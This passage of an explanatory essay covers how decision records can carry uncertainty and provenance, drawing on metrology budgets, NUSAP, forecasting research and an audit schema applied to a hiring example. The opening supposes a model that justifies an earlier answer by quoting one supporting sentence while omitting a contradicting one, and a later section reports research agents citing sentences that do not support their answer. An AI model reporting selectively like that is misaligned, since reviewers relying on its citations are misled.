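Software can prevent that mismatch here too, by applying RoB 2's published rules to the model's answers. Checking whether the quotation produced the answer is harder. Suppose a model answers "probably yes" when asked whether a trial concealed its assignments, and quotes a sentence about numbered, opaque envelopes. A tester could delete the sentence and run the model ten more times. If it still answers "probably yes" nine times, the answer must have depended mostly on something else, perhaps the size of the trial or the name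 of the hospital. RoB 2 lets reviewers infer good methods when an experienced trials unit ran a large study, but they should then record that as their reason.

People also make up reasons after reaching a conclusion, and those reasons can still be sound. Anyone who doubts the answer about the envelopes can check the quotation against the trial report, whether a person or a model chose it. But they would also have to check the rest of the report, because a model that had already produced the answer "probably yes" could accurately quote the sentence about opaque envelopes and omit a later one saying that staff had opened some of them early.

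## Record formats that carry uncertainty and origin

Cochrane's reviewers attach written reasons to a rating. Laboratories report a measurement with its uncertainty and the sources of that uncertainty. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a group of international measurement and standards bodies, publishes the general rules for doing this in *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008). Both practices are useful for decision records, but neither was designed for a number like a match score of 78.

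### Uncertainty budgets

For JCGM, a result is complete only with a statement of its uncertainty, and a detailed report should list every component of that uncertainty and how someone estimated it. Laboratories call this list an uncertainty budget. Suppose a laboratory measures a steel bar about one meter long at 20 °C. Its budget might look like this, in micrometers (thousandths of a millimeter):

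| Source of uncertainty | How the laboratory estimated it | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated readings differ | Statistics on ten readings | 3.0 |
| The instrument's calibration is inexact | The calibration certificate | 4.0 |
| The bar could be anywhere from 19.5 to 20.5 °C | Judgment about the room, and the known expansion of steel | 3.5 |

If the three components are unrelated, they combine as

$$\sqrt{3.0^2 + 4.0^2 + 3.5^2} = 6.1.$$

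The first row is what JCGM calls a Type A evaluation, which uses statistics on repeated observations. The other two are Type B, which covers everything else, including an informed degree of belief. Both types go into the same sum. A laboratory often multiplies the result by two or three to get a wider interval, and it has to state the multiplier so that a reader can undo the multiplication. A reader who thinks the room was less stable can replace the third row and redo the calculation.

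The budget only covers problems that someone thought of. It makes no allowance for a misread dial or an effect that nobody recognized.

Now suppose the order for the bar didn't specify a temperature. A steel bar of this size grows by about 12 micrometers per degree, so between 15 and 25 °C "the length of the bar" could mean values up to 120 micrometers apart. *Definitional uncertainty* is the part of measurement uncertainty that comes from limited detail in the definition of a quantity. JCGM describes it as the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of the quantity as defined. Adding "at 20 °C" to the order would reduce it, but using a better instrument would not.

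The "teamwork" criterion has the same problem. If it doesn't specify whether volunteer work counts, two careful recruiters can give the same CV different grades. Another hundred gradings would show how recruiters tend to interpret the criterion, but not which interpretation the employer wanted.

A hiring record can list its sources of uncertainty as a laboratory does, but it can't combine them in the same way. JCGM's rules are mainly for well-defined physical quantities with essentially one value, and the formula squares each component, so each must be an amount. The distance between "fair" and "good" has no known amount. Combining the sources into one figure would therefore require the same assumption about the gaps between ratings that created the false precision.

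### Five parts of a number

In 1990, the philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed NUSAP, a notation for the rough numbers that policymakers use. The name stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The spread is how far off the number could be. The assessment is an overall judgment of how reliable the number is, and the pedigree describes how people produced it.

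Here is how someone might fill it in for a pathologist's estimate and for applicant A from the hiring example, whose grades of excellent, fair and weak added up to 7 out of 12.

| | Tumor cell estimate | Applicant A's total |
|---|---|---|
| Numeral | 31 | 58.3 |
| Unit | Percent of the cells in the sample | Percent of the maximum points, under one coding of the grades |
| Spread | Typically off by about 14 points | One different grade moves it by at least 8.3 points |
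| Assessment | Too rough to show which side of 25% the sample is on | Usable for sorting a large group, risky for rejecting one person |
| Pedigree | One pathologist, by eye, without counting cells | One recruiter, written criteria, the software's default coding |

The unit is the most revealing entry for applicant A. Another pathologist could check a percentage of cells in a sample by counting, but a percentage of the maximum points has no meaning apart from the coding. Writing out the unit therefore warns readers before they get to the spread.

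### How likely, and how good the evidence is

Two equal numbers can rest on very different evidence, so the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses separate scales for probability and confidence. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, while confidence, rated from very low to very high, reflects the evidence and how much experts agree.

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) uses a fair coin to illustrate the difference between a probability and confidence in it. Most people would give heads a 50% chance and have high confidence in that figure. They might also give 50% to a question they know nothing about, but with low confidence. A decision record that stores only "0.5" loses this difference. The same happens when a family that resembles thousands of past cases and a family unlike any in the data both get a risk score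 of 0.5.

Organizations that have separate terms for probability and confidence don't always use both. The 2017 US intelligence assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election included a guide with 14 terms for probability, but its key judgments used none of them. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". A reader can't tell whether the NSA thought the claim was less likely or the evidence for it was thinner. The field "confidence: 0.7" in a decision record is ambiguous in the same way.

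### The case for fine numbers

Vague words can also mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30%. In their written report to President Kennedy, they described the plan as having "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report expected readers to take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favorable.

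Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy forecasts lose through such vagueness. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The 380 questions covered events such as elections and nuclear tests. The researchers rounded each forecast to the midpoint of a wider category. With three categories, for example, every forecast from 67% to 100% became 83.3%.

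The table gives the median increase in Brier score, a measure of forecast error. For a yes-or-no question, the score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. A 60% forecast scores $0.4^2 = 0.16$ if the event occurs and $0.6^2 = 0.36$ if it doesn't.

| Forecasters | Seven categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
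| Untrained individuals | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained teams | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| "Superforecasters", the top 2% each year | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

Rounding caused the largest percentage losses in accuracy for the best forecasters, partly because their errors were so small to begin with. Someone who gives 97% to an event that happens has a squared error of 0.0009, and rounding the forecast to 83.3% multiplies that by about 31. The loss is still real, since rounding discards information the forecaster had. Psychologist Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that concerns about false precision "can be real" but that too few categories made these forecasts less accurate.

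The study supports writing "70%" instead of "likely", but it is much weaker evidence for writing "71%" instead of "70%". The average superforecaster's forecasts were precise enough to support about 11 categories, each roughly nine points wide. This is a cautious minimum, because the researchers looked for the smallest number of categories at which the loss of accuracy from rounding was no longer statistically detectable. But about half of all forecasts were multiples of ten, so the forecasters seldom tried to distinguish 70% from 71%.

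The tournament's organizers worded each of these questions precisely enough for judges to record what happened, and forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before a question closed. The results should apply best to scores that can also be checked against an outcome, such as the chance that a loan will be repaid or that a firm will go bankrupt. A score for "fit" has no such outcome, so nobody can calculate what rounding a 78 to "good" would lose, if anything.

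A record should be no coarser than the recruiter's judgment. If a recruiter thinks an application is "good, nearly excellent", the record should keep those words. Software can shorten them to "good" for display, but it can't recover "nearly excellent" from a stored "good". Converting the phrase to 3.8 is different, because it records a number the recruiter never chose.

### Tracing a value to its source

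Readers can use a spread and a confidence level to judge how far to trust a number. To dispute it, they also need its provenance, meaning who or what produced it, from which evidence and by which rule. In *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, Alnasir (2026) says that when a model's output decides what happens next, the record should at least identify the model version, the state of the inputs, the rule or threshold, and the path taken as a result. If the output is a probability, its uncertainty may belong in the record too.

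PROV, a general standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), describes such histories with three kinds of item. *Entities* are things such as a file or a score, *activities* are processes that use or produce them, and *agents* are the people, organizations or software responsible. In the hiring example, applicant A's CV is an entity. Grading is an activity that uses the CV and generates another entity, the grade sheet. The recruiter is the agent. The software then derives the total of 7 from the grade sheet. A reader can follow the links back from 58.3 to the CV and see who did what at each step.

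Solozobov (2026) points out in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* that PROV has no specific class for a person's motives. The links would show that the recruiter graded teamwork "weak" after reading a particular version of the CV, but not why. An employer could attach a written reason as another entity, but would need its own rule requiring one.

### The Decision Event Schema

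Solozobov proposes the Decision Event Schema, a template for recording a single automated decision. Its six groups of fields all involve human judgment.

| Group | What it holds | Where judgment enters |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Inputs, with their sources and versions | Someone chose what to count, and an input can itself be a person's grade |
| Logic | Rules, model version, prediction, the model's confidence, and how the software combined them | Weights and thresholds began as choices but appear only as rules |
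| Boundary | Other systems that supplied information or will use the result | Someone decided whether another system's score is advice or a constraint |
| Quality | Confidence from 0 to 1, date of last calibration, completeness of the data, risk level from low to critical | Someone has to decide what makes a decision "high" risk |
| Human override | The original and changed results, who changed them and why | The reason is the reviewer's own account |
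| Time | Timestamps, order of events, and a code linking each record to the previous one | Someone decides how long to keep the record and how much detail it needs |

In a fraud detection example from *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026), a model scores a transaction 0.72. The threshold for human review is 0.75, so the payment goes through, and it later turns out to be fraudulent. Investigators would want to know whether the model should have scored it higher and whether 0.75 was a sensible threshold for that type of transaction. A full record would store 0.72 as the model's prediction and 0.75 as a rule with a version number.

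Solozobov adds that the record needs to include the circumstances that informed the threshold. The schema has no dedicated field for who chose 0.75 or why. It also has no standard field for an interval, though users can add their own measures of quality. If scoring the same transaction again could easily give 0.76, the investigators should treat it as a borderline case that fell on the wrong side of the threshold by chance. If repeated scores stay within 0.01, they should examine the model or the threshold instead.

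The amount of detail recorded is a further problem. The schema allows light, sampled and full records, with more detail suggested for decisions above a set risk level or with low confidence. A transaction that scores just below the review threshold may look routine, and its light record would then store "approved" but omit the 0.72 and the rule. Fraud that the model missed is likely to be in this group. For systems that the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk, Solozobov recommends at least the middle level for every decision, which would help.

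The rule about reasons also has a gap. As under Allegheny County's 2019 rules, a reviewer must give a reason for overriding a model but not for accepting its result. An employer could work around this by logging the reviewer's first view as a separate human decision before the software reveals the score, since the schema always requires an author and a reason for a decision made by a person.

Solozobov's case for the schema rests on a comparison with more than 25 existing formats and on speed estimates drawn from tests of other systems. It doesn't include an experiment in which investigators tried to reconstruct decisions from the records. The comparison is a reasonable guide to what other formats leave out, but it can't show how well people would fill in the new fields. Solozobov expects that filling them in will gradually become box-ticking, as happens with other compliance records.

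### Accurate logs of wrong values

Even a complete record holds only what the system received. Solozobov describes a transaction that should have scored 0.85 but scores 0.62 because the customer's recent activity hadn't reached the database. The log would give no sign of the error. It would correctly show the inputs, the model and the 0.62, and the codes that link the records would show that nobody had altered them since.

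*From Tool State to Scientific Action* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem in AI research agents, which are language models that search for evidence and choose what to do next. Faulty computer chips can return wrong numbers that look ordinary, so the usual checks miss them. The researchers saved correct and faulty versions of the same search scores and gave each version to the agents.

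In one test, an agent had to decide whether the scientific literature supported a claim about how brain cells die. It correctly answered "support" with both sets of scores, but it cited a different sentence each time, and neither supported the claim. An auditor who compared only the answers would have missed the change. Such changes were rare and recurred reliably in seven of 54 combinations of model, claim and faulty data, which covered only two claims. The researchers had chosen the combinations because the faults changed the search results.

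In another test, an agent used predicted scores to decide which compounds should get a heart-safety test. Faulty scores changed 39 decisions. Replacing the file of scores after the agent had read it corrected none of them, because the agent's working history still contained the old values. Returning the agent to the point before it read the file and supplying verified scores corrected all 39.

The same thing could happen with a human reviewer. If an employer discovers that a score of 58.3 should have been 66.7 and corrects the database, the reviewer's opinion may still reflect the wrong score. The record should keep the wrong score next to the corrected one, and someone who has seen neither should make the decision again.

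### Leaving a question open

A record also needs a way to show that the answer is unknown. In *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) designed an audit for results from AI research agents. The auditors register their rules before the run, and each decision ends as "pass", "refuted", "inconclusive" or "not evaluated". An inconclusive verdict must include a reason, either an incomplete audit or statistical uncertainty.

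Two of their audits examined, among other things, whether feedback from an agent's own experiments had improved its results. Both were inconclusive on this question. One was incomplete, with 59 of 60 planned comparisons available for one of its checks. The other had all 60, but the results were too uncertain to answer the question. Settling the first requires filling the gap in the audit, while settling the second probably requires a larger experiment. A score of 0.5 for each would have hidden this difference.

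The same two audits also tested whether a fresh agent could match the original result without seeing the history of the run. All 96 attempts failed. The researchers report a success rate of at most 4.7%, at 99% confidence, rather than zero. They ran these audits themselves and issued no formal certificates, so the audits show how the format works more than how it would perform under an outside examiner.

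### A full record for applicant A

Each of the proposals above preserves different information, and a hiring record can combine parts of them. In this hypothetical example, an employer filling a support job rejects anyone who scores below 65.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Teamwork, version 3: "Has solved problems together with colleagues" |
| Original grades | Experience excellent, writing fair, teamwork weak |
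| Grader and evidence | Recruiter 1, from the CV and cover letter. On teamwork: "All paid work was solo freelancing" |
| Repeat gradings | Recruiter 1, two weeks later: the same grades. Recruiter 2, without seeing them: excellent, fair, fair |
| Dissent | Recruiter 2 on teamwork: "Two years on a volunteer helpline, sharing cases with others." Unresolved |
| Coding and weights | 1, 2, 3, 4 with equal weights, the software's default. With 1, 2, 4, 8, A would rank above applicant B |
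| Total | 7 out of 12, displayed as 58.3 |
| Interval | The three gradings gave 7, 7 and 8. Too few for a 95% interval |
| Threshold | 65, set by the head of support to keep interviews to 20 a month |
| Validation | On 40 of last year's applications for this job, two recruiters chose the same grade 84 times out of 120. Prediction of job performance: not evaluated |
| Reviewer's first view | "Interview", entered before the software showed the total |
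| What the reviewer then saw | 58.3 and the label "below threshold" |
| Decision | Reject. Reason: "Below threshold" |

The decision depends on the teamwork grade. If it is fair rather than weak, A's total is 8, which the software displays as 66.7, and A gets an interview. The recruiters agree about what A did but disagree about whether people on a volunteer helpline are colleagues, and version 3 of the criterion doesn't cover this case. This is definitional uncertainty, so the employer can settle it by rewriting the criterion, which is cheaper than paying for more gradings.

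The last three rows record what "58.3, reject" leaves out. The reviewer wanted to interview A and changed their mind after seeing the total. Their only stated reason is the total, which contains no information about A that wasn't already in the application. The head of support chose the threshold to limit the number of interviews, so it isn't a judgment about A either, and it might have been lower in a quieter month.

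If A asks for a review, A could now describe the helpline work in more detail, or argue that a rule designed to save interview time shouldn't outweigh a reviewer's judgment. The 70% agreement between recruiters, recorded in the validation row, shows that the grades aren't arbitrary, but the employer can't claim that people with higher totals do the job better.

Most of this would fit into Solozobov's schema. The grades are inputs, the coding and the threshold are rules, and the reviewer's first view can be a separate event. The dissent and the validation details would need extra fields. But no format can guarantee that the entries are sincere. The reviewer's first view, for example, is useful only if the software hides the total until the reviewer records that view.

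### Time and privacy

Full records take little storage. Solozobov estimates 5 to 20 kilobytes for each, so 10,000 applications would take up at most 200 megabytes. The criterion, coding, threshold and validation are the same for everyone who applies for the job, so the employer can store them once and give each record a version number.

People's time costs much more. If a second grading and written reasons take ten minutes per application, 10,000 applications require almost 1,700 hours, close to a year's work for one person. The employer could limit the second grading to applicants within one grade of the threshold, plus a random 5% of the rest. If 3,000 applicants are within one grade, the sample adds 350, and the 3,350 applications take about 560 hours.

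The random group is worth the 58 hours it takes. If a careless recruiter grades an applicant weak on everything, the applicant's total is 3 out of 12, far below the threshold, and the first rule alone would never lead to a second review. The random sample will miss most such applicants, but it will show the employer how often this happens.

Detailed records also expose more if they leak. A recruiter's reason might mention an illness that explains a gap in a CV. Solozobov suggests storing personal inputs as hashes, which are codes calculated from the data. An auditor can use a hash to confirm that a particular CV is the one the recruiter read, but nobody can read the CV from the hash. Once the employer deletes the CV, the auditor can no longer find out what the recruiter saw. Hashing protects a grade only if the software mixes in a secret value, because otherwise anyone can hash all four possible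 grades and see which code matches.

Solozobov recommends encrypting evidence that a later reader may need, with a separate key for each person. Destroying a person's key has the same effect as deleting their data, but leaves the rest of the log intact. This suits contestable judgments better because the reasons remain readable for as long as someone might dispute them. The employer still has to choose when to destroy the key, and an applicant who complains after that date will have only the score.

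### Grades of quality that become scores

NUSAP's pedigree grades how well founded a number is, using ordered categories. Its weakness is that people tend to turn such categories into numbers. This happened in life-cycle assessment, which adds up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. Databases in that field grade each figure from 1 to 5 on points such as its age and how well it matches the region in question, then convert the grades into numerical margins of error. Experts originally chose the conversion factors by judgment, but a reader who sees only the final margin may take it for a statistical result.

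Solozobov's own work also turns judgments into scores, on a smaller scale. Solozobov rates how easily four kinds of decision system can fill the schema's six groups of fields, using categories such as "fillable" and "partially fillable", and then calculates the share of groups rated fillable. Solozobov also tries a version that gives half a point for "partially fillable".

| System | Only "fillable" counts | "Partially" counts half |
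|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Machine learning combined with rules | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Machine learning with human review | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Several AI agents working together | 0.00 | 0.17 |

The order is the same in both columns, which is all Solozobov claims, calling the ratio a rough stand-in for the available evidence. But in the first column, the drop from the first row to the second is about twice the drop from the third to the fourth, while in the second column it is less than half. Anyone who used the ratios to decide where better logging was most urgent could reach opposite conclusions depending on the column.

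An employer could easily make the same mistake with applicant A's record. Suppose the software gives every record a completeness score, with one point for each of the 13 items in the table. A record that lacks only the evidence for the grades would score 92%, and so would one that lacks only the label on the reviewer's screen. An applicant who wants to dispute a "weak" grade needs the evidence far more than the label. A list of the missing items would take one more line than the percentage and would show which of the two is missing.
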